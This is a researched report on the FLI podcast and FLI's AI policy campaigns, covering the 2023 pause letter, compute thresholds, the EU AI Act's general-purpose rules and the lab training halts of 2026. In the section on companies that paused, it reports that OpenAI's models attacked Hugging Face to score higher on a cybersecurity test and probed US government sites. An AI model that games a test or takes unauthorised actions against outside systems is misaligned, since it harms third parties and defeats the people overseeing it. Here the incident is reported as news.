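# The Future of Life Institute Podcast on AI governance: the pause letter, the EU AI Act, compute controls and the AI summits

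## The podcast and the organisation behind it

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from powerful technologies, above all artificial intelligence. It has published the Future of Life Institute Podcast, a long-form interview show, since 2015. From 2023 on, FLI campaigned for several of the AI policies that guests discussed on the show, so the podcast is partly journalism and partly the work of a participant in the debate. In March 2023, FLI published an open letter (the pause letter) asking for a pause on the largest AI projects. It also pressed for legal duties for AI developers in the European Union, controls on computing power and international agreement.

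### What FLI does, and with what money

Five people founded FLI in 2014: the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark and the AI researcher Viktoriya Krakovna. FLI's description of itself in Apple's podcast directory lists three main strands of work: grants for reducing risk, educational outreach, and advocacy inside the United Nations, the US government and the institutions of the European Union. It is best known there for the Asilomar AI Principles, an early set of AI governance principles that came out of its 2017 conference in California. The same description includes climate change among FLI's concerns, but its website now lists only AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons as focus areas.

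The podcast overlaps with FLI's other work. Aguirre wrote an essay called *Keep the Future Human*, and FLI released a podcast interview with him under the same title in March 2025. FLI also offered more than $100,000 in prizes for videos and other digital media that would bring the essay's ideas to a wider public.

FLI has advocacy staff who work directly on legislation. According to his FLI profile, Risto Uuk, the institute's head of European policy and research, helped shape the parts of the EU AI Act (the European Union's general law on AI) that deal with general-purpose AI and systemic risk.

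FLI's early money came largely from Elon Musk, who gave $10 million for its first research grants in 2015. In 2021, Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, donated holdings in another cryptocurrency, Shiba Inu, that were then valued at about $665 million. FLI has called the gift unconditional, meaning it could spend the money on lobbying or anything else. FLI lobbies in Washington and Brussels, and few other nonprofits concerned with AI risk have had comparable funds for it.

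### Training runs, frontier models and compute

Most of the policies at issue refer to how AI models come into existence, and three terms recur.

An AI model like the one behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers called parameters. A *training run* is the computation that sets them. The computer works through an enormous body of text or other data, repeatedly making a prediction, measuring the error and adjusting the parameters slightly to reduce it. This happens before anyone uses the model. Training is expensive, takes weeks or months and happens in data centres full of specialised chips, so people who want to slow AI down or supervise it often start with training runs.

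*Compute* is the computing power that goes into training or running a model. For training, the usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), meaning one basic piece of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. A common rule of thumb for language models is

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens of training data,

where a token is a word or a fragment of one. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If one chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10,000 such chips finish the job in roughly 17 days. The attraction for a regulator is that a developer can estimate this figure before the run begins. Nobody can do that with the same confidence for what the finished model will be able to do.

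A *frontier model* is one at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model when FLI published the pause letter but stopped being one long ago. A rule that applies to "frontier models" will therefore cover different systems each year unless its drafters set a fixed numerical threshold.

### Three hosts and about 280 episodes

Ariel Conn hosted the show in its early years, followed by Lucas Perry and then Gus Docker. Docker studied philosophy and computer science at the University of Copenhagen. According to FLI's page on him, he is active in Effective Altruism Denmark, part of a movement that has long treated AI as a major risk. The podcast's "About" page lists him as host and director, and FLI describes the podcast there as part of a broader mission that includes grantmaking, education and policy advocacy.

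The format has changed little, with one host talking to usually one guest for an hour or more. In June 2026, the Play Podcasts directory entry *Future of Life Institute Podcast* listed 269 episodes and about 310 hours of audio, with a median length of an hour and five minutes. Another listing that month showed 271 episodes. At least twelve more had come out by 2 December 2026, bringing the total to at least 281. FLI advertises the show as weekly, while Play Podcasts calls it fortnightly. Ten episodes appeared in the ten weeks from 23 September to 2 December, so the show was weekly by then.

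The podcast's busiest year was 2019, with 55 episodes, though AI policy accounted for little of that output. Nearly half belonged to *Not Cool*, a 27-part series on climate change that FLI released between September and November. The archive also includes 29 episodes of the AI Alignment Podcast, which ran from 2018 to 2020 and covered how to make AI systems pursue what people want, and eight episodes of *Imagine A World*, a series from autumn 2023 about hopeful versions of the year 2045.

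The podcast nevertheless covered policy well before the pause letter. *AI: Global Governance, National Policy, and Public Trust*, an episode from Conn's time, featured Allan Dafoe, then head of the Governance of AI Program at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Jessica Cussins, an AI policy specialist at FLI. They discussed national and international strategies, the risks and benefits of regulating AI, public trust, the dangers of an AI race, and how AI would change wealth and power. Much of that agenda would fit an episode from 2026, but the list of topics includes no specific policy instrument, such as a pause or compute controls.

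The podcast has mixed coverage with campaigning for just as long. According to the 2021 notes collected in *Explore every episode of the podcast Future of Life Institute Podcast*, Tegmark and FLI's core team used one episode to look back on their favourite projects of the previous year, including FLI's comments on a European Union white paper. The following month, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Zachary Kallenborn, an expert on drone swarms, discussed autonomous weapons, including a possible ban on small anti-personnel ones, and the notes directed listeners to a new website about such weapons. Other notes from that spring included links to FLI's policy job openings and appeals for donations.

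### How far coverage and campaign overlap

This rough count covers the 24 episodes from 2026 identified on FLI's pages, twelve from the months up to June and twelve from 17 July to 2 December. At least 27 appeared in that period, so the sample is most of the year's output. Episodes are classified by their titles and, where FLI supplies them, short summaries.

| Counted | Rule | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
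| Mainly about AI policy | The main subject is what governments should do, forbid or agree on | 5 of 24 (Aguirre on AI tools, Bullock, Fihn, Miotti, Toscano) |
| Guest from FLI | The guest co-founded FLI or belongs to its team | 6 of 24 (Aguirre twice, Javorsky twice, Chita-Tegmark, Tegmark) |
| Guest opposed to FLI's policy line | The title or summary presents a case against restricting advanced AI | 0 of 24 |

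The number of policy episodes depends on how broadly one defines policy. Claire Boine's episode on AI companions covers legal gaps in the EU and the US but is mostly about addictive design. Katrina Manson's episode is about human control of AI-assisted military strikes, and Aguirre's second episode, *Give AI Rights, Lose Control Forever*, has a legal question in its title. Counting all three would raise the number to eight, a third of the sample.

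The podcast may include more disagreement than its episode titles show, since a guest who shares FLI's fears may still think one of its remedies is unworkable. In May 2025 the show also hosted Ben Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build human-level AI and publicly rejected a pause in 2023. Still, the 2026 guest list was lopsided for a show about contested policy, with a quarter of the episodes featuring FLI's own people and none featuring an evident opponent.

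The episode titles examined here rarely name the policies that FLI was promoting. In FLI's index of episode pages, about 160 titles begin with a number or a letter from A to M. None of these mentions the EU AI Act. One mentions pausing AI (with the activist Holly Elmore), two mention compute (both with the researcher Lennart Heim) and one mentions an AI summit (with Mark Brakel of FLI). The only bans they mention concern weapons. None of the 24 episode titles from 2026 mentions the EU AI Act either, and one mentions a ban, *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence*, with Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group Control AI. Titles understate the coverage, however, since Boine's episode discusses European law without naming it in the title.

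Much of the show in 2026 covered subjects other than policy. Five of the 24 episodes deal with AI companions, emotional attachment or the effects of AI on human psychology and family life, as many as deal mainly with policy. (Michael Toscano's, on family-centred AI policy, counts under both.) Job replacement was another theme, both in Aguirre's case for building AI tools instead of replacements for people and in the title of FLI's *The Trillion-Dollar AI Race to Replace Us (with Garrison Lovely)*. In November Tegmark and the AI safety campaigner Connor Leahy each came on to discuss swarms of AI agents. Other episodes covered why AI evaluations are broken, AI and biosecurity, cancer research and two short films. Some of this is campaign material too, since FLI's current projects include "Protect What's Human" and "The Pro-Human AI Declaration", but the campaign is broader than the one for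 a six-month pause.

### How the show handles its ties

Docker interviews people who founded or help to run FLI, his employer. FLI is usually open about this. Docker introduces Brakel as a colleague, and the notes to the October 2026 episode with Chita-Tegmark begin by identifying her as a co-founder of FLI. FLI identified Tallinn the same way in 2021.

Episode summaries don't always disclose a guest's connection to FLI. The summaries of two 2026 episodes on AI and cancer refer to Emilia Javorsky by name or as a "physician-scientist" without mentioning FLI, although she had spoken as a member of its core team in January 2021. The claim that AI companies oversell their cures bears on how fast AI should advance, even though cancer research is hardly FLI's most sensitive subject, and a listener deciding how much weight to give that claim would want to know about the connection.

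A guest can also be tied to FLI by agreeing with its programme without being on its payroll, and neither a job title nor an introduction as a "colleague" will show this. The title of the 2026 episode with Miotti, for example, makes the guest's position plain enough, but listeners have to know FLI's own position to notice that the guest and the host organisation agree.

The feed also includes some episodes that are not FLI's own interviews. The 2026 episode with Ryan Kidd of MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, came from another podcast, *The Cognitive Revolution*. In February 2021 Perry released a conversation about meditation and identity with a note that it was "not an FLI Podcast" but a personal selection. These episodes count towards the total, so it slightly overstates how much FLI has produced itself.

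### FLI's other audio

One of two productions easily confused with the podcast is a narrated version of the EU AI Act Newsletter. Uuk leads the newsletter, and its written edition has over 50,000 subscribers. The newsletter probably helps explain why the main show's titles don't mention the Act, since FLI already had a regular outlet for people who follow European legislation closely, run by an editor who had worked on the text.

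The other is *ProHuman*, a six-part series that FLI made with the magazine *Foreign Policy* and The Elders, a group of former political leaders and other public figures that Nelson Mandela founded. In each episode one of the Elders, rather than Docker, questions an expert. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, talks to the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio about why countries cannot manage AI risks on their own, and to Russell about which AI uses or behaviours governments should ban internationally and how they could verify such a ban. Other episodes cover safety standards, cooperation between governments on trustworthy AI, the sharing of benefits, and whether the world needs new institutions.

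All six episodes of *ProHuman* concern international governance, which the main podcast focused on far less in the same year. The main podcast's nearest equivalents were Miotti's case for a global ban and a September conversation with Beatrice Fihn, former head of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, about what an AI deal between the United States and China would look like.

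## The six-month pause: what was asked and how it was defended

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", but it didn't specify who would verify it. If the labs could not arrange a pause quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium.

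FLI also asked the labs to write shared safety protocols with independent experts. Outside experts would audit the protocols, and any system that followed them was to be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". FLI did not say whether training could resume after six months if no such protocols existed. Because the pause was to last "at least" six months and the safety standard was so high, a lab could reasonably have read the request as open-ended.

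The letter also did not define how to measure whether a system was "more powerful than GPT-4". The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (31 March 2023) proposed total training compute as a good proxy for power and suggested that a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. It gave no number, and OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training compute, so a rival lab could only have guessed the threshold.

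Under FLI's proposal, research in general could continue, systems already on the market could stay in use, and any lab behind OpenAI could keep training until it caught up. The request was therefore much narrower than a ban on AI research. It also differed from a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at practically everything. Such a ban would allow the next model as long as it fell short of superintelligence, whereas the 2023 pause would have temporarily stopped the next model whatever it turned out to be. The two can be combined. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the US senator announced legislation for a permanent ban in September 2026 and renewed his demand for a pause.

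### A letter written in a hurry

In the Future of Life Institute's *Special* episode, FLI co-founder Jaan Tallinn gives an insider's account of the drafting. Nathan Labenz interviewed him for another podcast, *The Cognitive Revolution*, in April 2023, about four weeks after the release of GPT-4, and FLI released the recording on its own feed on 6 July. Tallinn had helped to launch the campaign, but he was also an investor in and board observer at Anthropic, one of the labs it targeted. He said he bought stakes in such companies to have a voice in them, not to make money.

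Tallinn said the pause letter began with an FLI catch-up call on 21 March. The published letter is dated 22 March, and the press had it by the 29th. Tallinn conceded that several weeks of work would have made it much better, but FLI preferred to move quickly.

The aim was to create what game theorists call common knowledge. Many people, including some inside the AI companies, were worried about the race between those companies but mostly said so in private. A public list of names would let each of them see that the others were worried too, and that everyone else could see this. Tallinn also complained that the labs often spoke of a future need to slow down without saying when. OpenAI had written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and FLI answered in the letter that this point had come.

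Some drafts of the letter included the six-month figure and others did not. Tallinn argued for keeping it because completing a pause would give people confidence that pausing is possible. He also argued that a refusal would be more informative if the request was for only six months. If labs refused to stop indefinitely, anyone could still claim that the labs would have accepted a six-month pause. His reasons had little to do with what researchers could finish in that time.

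The argument is clever, but the letter's wording weakens it. The letter asked for a pause of "at least" six months, with verification and a near-impossible safety standard, so labs that refused could have been objecting to any of those terms.

### Signatures and reactions

On launch day Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who ran the AI company Stability AI. Some early names were fake. FLI said in its FAQ that somebody had shared the embargoed letter on social media and that others had maliciously added people to the list. FLI then tightened its checks. The count had reached 31,810 by August 2026.

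The labs said little about the letter. Tallinn recalled that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, approved of its spirit but then qualified his approval, and that Google's Sundar Pichai welcomed the discussion but said government action would be needed. Tallinn knew of no statement from Google DeepMind or Anthropic. He still thought there was a double-digit percentage chance of an actual pause.

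Some of the sharpest criticism came from people FLI had cited. The letter's first footnote lists "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors. The four answered with a joint statement at the end of March 2023. They objected that the letter dwelt on hypothetical future minds and fed the hype about AI. The harms that mattered, they said, were already happening and came from companies' choices: exploited workers, data taken without consent, and power concentrated in few hands. They wanted rules on transparency and accountability for existing systems.

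FLI replied to this kind of criticism in its FAQ that it cared about present harms too, and pointed to its support for existing governance efforts, including the EU AI Act. That answers the charge of indifference but not the criticism of the remedy, since a pause on models above GPT-4 would have done nothing about a biased system already in use. Holly Elmore, who ran the US branch of the protest group Pause AI, acknowledged this limit in FLI's February 2024 episode *Holly Elmore on Pausing AI, Hardware Overhang, Safety Research, and Protesting*. She said a pause would keep current harms from getting worse and prevent new ones, but would not end those already under way.

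Elmore's own change of work was also evidence that the letter had an effect. She was working on animal welfare when it came out. People in the AI safety community had long assumed that the public would dismiss talk of AI catastrophe, and she thought FLI would never have published the letter if it had listened to them. Polls taken afterwards persuaded her that most Americans wanted regulation, and she moved into campaigning.

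### The argument for stopping together

Put in order, Tallinn's case runs like this:

1. Every much larger training run carries an unknown risk of catastrophe.
2. Only a few labs can carry out such runs.
3. Each of those labs expects the others to continue, so none will stop alone.
4. The labs therefore need to stop at the same time, by agreement or under government order.

In the Future of Life Institute episode, Tallinn estimated that each tenfold increase in training compute carried a 1 to 50% risk of ending all life on the planet. He took the geometric mean, about 7%, as a single figure. He guessed that perhaps five or six more tenfold increases were feasible, after which humanity would be more likely dead than not.

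His own middle figure doesn't get him that far. If each step carries an independent 7% risk, the total over six steps is

1 − (1 − 0.07)⁶ ≈ 35%,

and passing 50% would take about 11% per step. He offered no model behind the range, either, so it is best read as a measure of how unsure he was. But the argument doesn't need his numbers. Even 1% per step adds up to nearly 6% over six steps, which is an extraordinary risk for a few companies to take on everyone's behalf. Someone who rejects the argument has to believe that the risk is far below 1%, or that stopping would not reduce it.

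Tallinn counted OpenAI, Google with DeepMind, and Anthropic as the three leading labs. He expected about a dozen organisations to be capable of a training run beyond GPT-4 within two years. He also said that such runs used so much power that governments could notice them, and compared them to uranium enrichment.

In discussing the claim about racing, Tallinn described Anthropic's reasoning that researchers learn to make AI safe by working on the most capable models, so a safety-minded lab has to build them. Labenz pointed out that this only holds if somebody else is going to build them anyway. If nobody trained a successor to GPT-4, every lab could study GPT-4-class models without rushing. Tallinn agreed that race pressure was one explanation that fitted the evidence, though he called Anthropic's position a genuine dilemma. Three years later, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum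 grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the same situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if they defect than if they cooperate.

### China, the calendar and the day after

The usual objection to the pause was that China would carry on. Tallinn thought in 2023 that Chinese developers were not racing as hard as the American labs were racing each other, and that Beijing was unlikely to tolerate a company releasing something it couldn't control. He said an international agreement would become necessary over two years or more. The Future of Life Institute argued in its FAQ that six months is not long enough for anyone to catch up.

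That claim is now harder to defend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in November 2026 that US frontier companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, a six-month American pause could use up the whole lead.

Elmore argued on the Future of Life Institute podcast that the United States should pause regardless of what China did, and should go first because it was ahead, however large or small its lead. If a neighbour is building a bomb that might blow up in their face, she said, building one too is no protection. Docker countered that an American company might be likelier than a Chinese one to build a superintelligence that does what people want, so getting there first would itself improve safety. The disagreement comes down to how likely anyone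 is to keep control of such a system. If control is nearly hopeless, Elmore is right and the builder's nationality hardly matters, but if it is only difficult, who builds it first could matter a lot.

FLI admitted in its FAQ that new regulators, auditing and liability rules would take longer than six months, and hoped that a pause would build political will for them. Tallinn listed more modest gains: half a year's experience with chatbots that can pass for human, progress on interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), and better tests of what models can do. When Labenz asked what would make him comfortable with resuming, Tallinn said that the acceptable risk was not zero and that he would like tests at every stage of a training run that gave some guarantee about the result, but he had no finished list of conditions. Pressed for a path to safety, he compared himself to a doctor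 giving a patient a bad but not hopeless prognosis.

Elmore defended the lack of a plan as a matter of principle. Pause AI asks for a global pause on frontier models with no end date. She saw no duty to tell companies when they could restart, because she thought they should have to show that their product was safe. She was willing to consider waiting a century. Her position is consistent, but it gives up the main attraction of FLI's proposal, which was that a lab could agree to it without abandoning its business.

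Docker also brought up the view that safety researchers need the newest models to learn anything. Elmore found it suspicious that this theory made its believers billions of dollars, and asked why researchers needed to see inside the largest models when they didn't yet understand the smallest. She conceded that experiments on advanced models might be the right method, but she didn't want everything to depend on it.

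### Hardware overhang

Docker thought the most common objection to a pause was the risk of an overhang. A hardware overhang is a stock of unused computing capacity that could allow a sudden jump in AI capability when the pause ends.

A hypothetical example shows how much the length of the pause matters. Suppose the compute a lab can use for one training run grows fourfold a year, even while training is halted.

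| Length of pause | Growth in usable compute | In Tallinn's tenfold steps |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 4^0.5 = 2 times | 0.3 |
| One year | 4 times | 0.6 |
| Five years | 4^5 = 1,024 times | 3 |

After six months the lab could start a run twice as big as the largest it could have managed before. It would have reached that size without the pause, but now it gets there in one jump, without intermediate models that might have shown signs of trouble. A doubling is a small jump, so the objection has little force against FLI's six months. It has much more force against the indefinite pause that Elmore wanted, which could end in a thousandfold jump.

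Her main reply was that the growth would not continue. Data centres are the chief buyers of advanced chips, manufacturers won't stockpile chips that nobody orders, and engineers would take other jobs. If growth fell from fourfold to 1.5-fold a year, the overhang after five years would be a factor of about 8 instead of 1,024. She also cited a report from the research group AI Impacts, which had looked for overhangs in other technologies and found hardly any, though she admitted that relevant evidence is hard to find.

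Docker countered that gamers and cryptocurrency miners would keep buying chips, and that algorithms might keep improving because they are useful for so much else. A stronger objection to her reply is that a pause on training would still let people use existing models. Running those models takes large numbers of advanced chips, so demand for chips would fall but probably not collapse.

Elmore did take one lesson from the objection, which was that a pause leaves no margin if it begins when labs are already close to a dangerous model. A small improvement in algorithms or a little hidden compute could then be enough for someone to build one. She therefore opposed the "surgical pause", in which labs would train right up to the danger point and then stop, and wanted to stop early.

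### From a pause to a prohibition

FLI's next big appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, set no fixed duration. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. FLI's open-letter page showed 134,015 signatures for it in August 2026, more than four times as many as the pause letter had.

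The new demand is easier to sign because it doesn't threaten any product in use, but it is harder to apply because it depends on what a model can do rather than how much compute went into it. Elmore had already remarked that if people knew which capabilities would lead to catastrophe, they would have solved most of the problem.

Andrea Miotti of Control AI argued for a global ban on superintelligence on the podcast in February 2026. The show notes for the episode, the Future of Life Institute's *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence*, list industry lobbying, a comparison with tobacco regulation, race dynamics and controls on AI that improves itself. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, published that June, Miotti (2026) argued that no known method would keep people in control of AI vastly smarter than they are, and that even if one company found a method,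 nothing would stop another from rushing ahead without it. He proposed that countries ban superintelligence at home, agree to ban it everywhere, and respond to violations with export controls and sanctions. He named the former US national security adviser Susan Rice and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon among the supporters of a ban.

Miotti admits that relations with China would make a treaty hard to achieve, but notes that people said the same of nuclear non-proliferation, and that nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945. The comparison makes his proposal look easier than it is. Several countries have built nuclear weapons since then, and the world survived because they did not use them. By his own account, a superintelligence would act without anyone deciding to use it, so his treaty would have to stop anyone from ever building one.

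### Companies that paused on their own

No leading lab announced a pause in 2023, so Tallinn's hope that a first halt would build confidence for later ones could not be tested then. Two labs did stop in 2026.

OpenAI halted training in July, after its models attacked the AI startup Hugging Face in an attempt to score higher on a cybersecurity test, and again in September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident of additional safeguards and expected to have to "hit pause" again. OpenAI's "Managing frontier AI risk" (November 2026) dates the September halt from the 20th to 1 October, and Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) likewise gives its length as 11 days. Condon, however, reports that the company decided to halt only on Friday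 the 25th. Because these accounts disagree about when the pause began, it hardly meets the pause letter's standard of "public and verifiable".

Anthropic's delay had no such trigger. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights (its parameters, which a thief could copy) and improve its alignment. Amodei announced the delay in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", where he said Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. He also called pausing or halting AI progress "infeasible and undesirable".

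| | FLI's request, 2023 | OpenAI, September 2026 | Anthropic, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stops | Training of anything above GPT-4 | Training of its latest models | Pretraining of its next model |
| For how long | At least six months | 11 days | At least six weeks |
| Who stops | All key actors | One company | One company |
| Who decides when to resume | Not stated | OpenAI | Anthropic |

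These halts count against the strict version of Tallinn's claim that no lab will stop alone, since both companies did so during a fierce race. But the race seems to have limited how long they stopped. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart, and a lab that thinks this way will not pause for six months unless its competitors do too.

There is some evidence that Tallinn's other aim, turning private worry into common knowledge, was met. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recounts that in 2026 employees of the leading labs signed their own letter, asking governments to back an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing AI development. It is hard to tell how much of this goes back to FLI, and the Hugging Face attack probably influenced OpenAI more than any open letter did, since Altman said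 the breach had affected him "viscerally".

Anthropic has come to accept much of FLI's 2023 design, at least on paper. In June 2026 it floated a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, and said that all the leading labs would have to take part and be able to prove they had slowed down. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he doubted it was a genuine call to slow down. In Fortune (2026), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the labs' temporary changes of pace but asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" rather than ad hoc decisions. In 2023 FLI had wanted governments to impose a halt if the labs would not. But as OpenAI's September pause began to make news, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

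## General-purpose AI and the EU AI Act

No government ordered the pause, but FLI got much of what it wanted from its lobbying in Brussels on the EU AI Act. From 2021 it argued that the Act should put duties on the developers of models like GPT-4 as well as on the businesses that use them, and the adopted law does so. The podcast gave the Act very little airtime. One chapter of a November 2023 interview with Mark Brakel, FLI's policy director, is named after the Act and lasts about twelve minutes.

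### Rules sorted by use

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 as a kind of product-safety law, with rules that depend on what people use an AI system for. The Commission's *AI Act* overview lists four levels of risk. The law bans some uses, such as social scoring. High-risk uses, such as sorting job applications or scoring exams, are legal, but providers must show that they have dealt with bias and other dangers. For chatbots and deepfakes, the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with AI. The law adds no new duties for most other AI.

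This classification relies on a system's "intended purpose", the use its provider describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. A CV-sorting program has an intended purpose, but GPT-4 doesn't, since the same model can sort CVs, write poems or answer patients. Under the original design, a developer that named no high-risk purpose could escape the heavy duties, while a small firm that turned the model into a CV sorter would take on all of them. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, compared this to fitting a square peg into a round hole.

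Lawmakers eventually wrote separate rules for such models. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a *general-purpose AI model* as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. Models still in research or prototyping don't count. A *systemic risk* is a risk specific to the most capable of these models. It must significantly affect the EU market, through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and be able to spread at scale through the products built on them.

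"Most capable" means matching or exceeding the most advanced models on record, so the standard rises as models improve. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP meets it, and the Commission can designate others, for example because they have very many users. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, objects that systemic risk is less a concrete threshold than a legal term for uncertainty about what these models will do. Brakel would probably accept this description but not see it as a flaw. On the podcast he argued for "constructive ambiguity", because legislators would have to rewrite a very precise law whenever a new kind of risk appeared.

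### What FLI asked for

The podcast discussed current AI policy before the EU had published a draft law. In February 2020, the month of the European Commission's white paper on AI, the podcast's AI Alignment series featured Nicolas Moës, who represented the think tank The Future Society in Brussels, and Jared Brown, FLI's adviser on government affairs. They discussed whether present-day policy matters for the risks of far more powerful AI, and why people worried about those risks should get involved. According to its *EU AI Act* page, FLI commented on the white paper and published an open letter from European AI researchers before the draft came out.

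The Future of Life Institute (FLI) first responded to the draft in August 2021 with its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act*. A reading note on the paper, *FutureOfLifeInstitute2021PositionPaperAIAct*, gives its three main recommendations as accounting for the full and future risks of AI, better protecting fundamental rights, and boosting European innovation. FLI supported the first partly by citing an existing harm: GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, often produced sentences that linked Muslims with violence.

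FLI made its case more specific in 2022. Open Future's *Future of Life Institute’s paper on GPAI* (2022) quotes FLI's argument that the Act should cover general-purpose AI by default because it is software and can spread into new areas much faster than the EU can pass new laws. That October, ten civil society groups, including the digital rights organisations EDRi and Access Now, backed an FLI letter. Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022) records that they wanted developers and users to share the Act's duties according to their control, resources and capabilities.

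Industry's main objection was that such duties would hold Europe back. In *FLI Position Paper*, Brakel and Uuk (2023) replied that investment in computing power, data and talent, not regulation, would decide the fate of European AI. That November, Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral, objected on different grounds. He said that the Act was about product safety and that it made no sense to regulate an engine apart from its use.

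FLI also faced criticism from people who had no AI products to sell. In a 2024 paper, Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres described it as part of a wealthy network of organisations preoccupied with superhuman AI, and argued that talk of "safety" helps developers to evade accountability. But Gebru, who had also criticised the pause letter, wanted much the same from the Act as FLI. According to the AI Now Institute's *GPAI is high risk should not be excluded from EU AI Act*, she was among the experts who argued in April 2023 that general-purpose AI must not be exempt, with the support of more than 50 signatories. So the demand can't have depended on FLI's fears about extinction.

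### The hospital and its chatbot

Brakel recorded his interview, *Mark Brakel on the UK AI Summit and the Future of AI Policy*, on 2 November 2023, during the first AI summit, and the Future of Life Institute released it on 17 November. He asks listeners to imagine a hospital that builds a chatbot on GPT-4 to deal with patients. Under the AI Act's original design, he says, the hospital would be liable for everything the chatbot produced, even though the hospital might not understand what it had bought.

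Suppose the chatbot gives worse advice to patients who write in broken Dutch. A careful hospital might notice and restrict the topics or have a nurse check the answers, but it couldn't inspect the training data to find the cause or retrain GPT-4. OpenAI could do both, and its fix would reach every customer at once. Otherwise, each customer would have to discover the fault separately. The Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Act* similarly argues that a single model can end up in hundreds of specialised systems, too many for enforcement agencies to keep up with one by one.

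The example somewhat overstates the hospital's burden. Emergency triage is on the Act's high-risk list, but a chatbot that only books appointments isn't a high-risk system, so the hospital would mainly have to tell patients that they were talking to a machine. "Liable" is also too broad, because breaches of the Act lead to orders and fines, while an injured patient has to seek compensation under other laws.

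The adopted rules fix part of the problem. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a developer must give businesses that build on its model the documentation they need, and cooperate so that they can meet their own obligations. In August 2026, the Commission opened a channel through which those businesses can report a developer that doesn't comply. But the hospital is still responsible for its own system, and it may not be able to repair a fault even if it has documentation about it.

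### Three governments and a compromise

Brakel told Docker that lawmakers had already updated the Act to put responsibility in the right place, but this was premature. France, Germany and Italy were soon resisting binding rules for these models. The day after FLI released the episode, the press reported on a joint paper in which the three countries proposed codes of conduct that would at first carry no sanctions. They argued that the risk lay in how people applied AI, not in the technology itself.

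Their resistance also complicates Brakel's account of lobbying, which blamed the Act's delays and exemptions mostly on lobbyists for large American companies. France and Germany had their own developers to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. FLI was lobbying too, and Uuk gives FLI's registration number in the EU's transparency register in *The EU AI Act Newsletter*.

Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023 that kept binding duties, in two tiers:

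| Who | Duties |
|---|---|
| Every provider of a general-purpose model | Keep technical documentation for regulators; inform businesses that build on the model; have a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training content |
| Providers of models with systemic risk, in addition | Notify the Commission; evaluate the model; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; protect the model against theft and attack |

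Open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties in the first row unless they pose systemic risk.

The three governments did get a code, but it supplements the law instead of replacing it. The Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025, about two months after the legal deadline. It explains how developers can meet their duties on transparency, copyright and safety. Developers can choose another way to comply, and signing the code gives them no automatic presumption of compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed, while Meta refused.

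Brakel cited fines of 4 to 6% of annual turnover, which match the Commission's 2021 proposal. Steptoe's *What Are the Risks in Case of Non-Compliance* (2024) lists final ceilings from 1% for misleading the authorities to 7% for banned uses. For general-purpose models, the European Commission's *Article 101* page gives a maximum of 3% or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion, compared with €2 to 3 billion under Brakel's range. He thought that companies feared damage to their reputation more than fines.

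### Audits, and who chooses the test

The Act requires outside auditors for only a small number of applications, and Brakel wanted them for models like GPT-4 too. He said he hoped the word "evals", AI researchers' shorthand for evaluations, would quickly fall out of use. He pointed out that anyone can evaluate something, such as a person's height, without measuring the right thing. He preferred audits like those in the financial sector, where an independent third party checks a company against set metrics.

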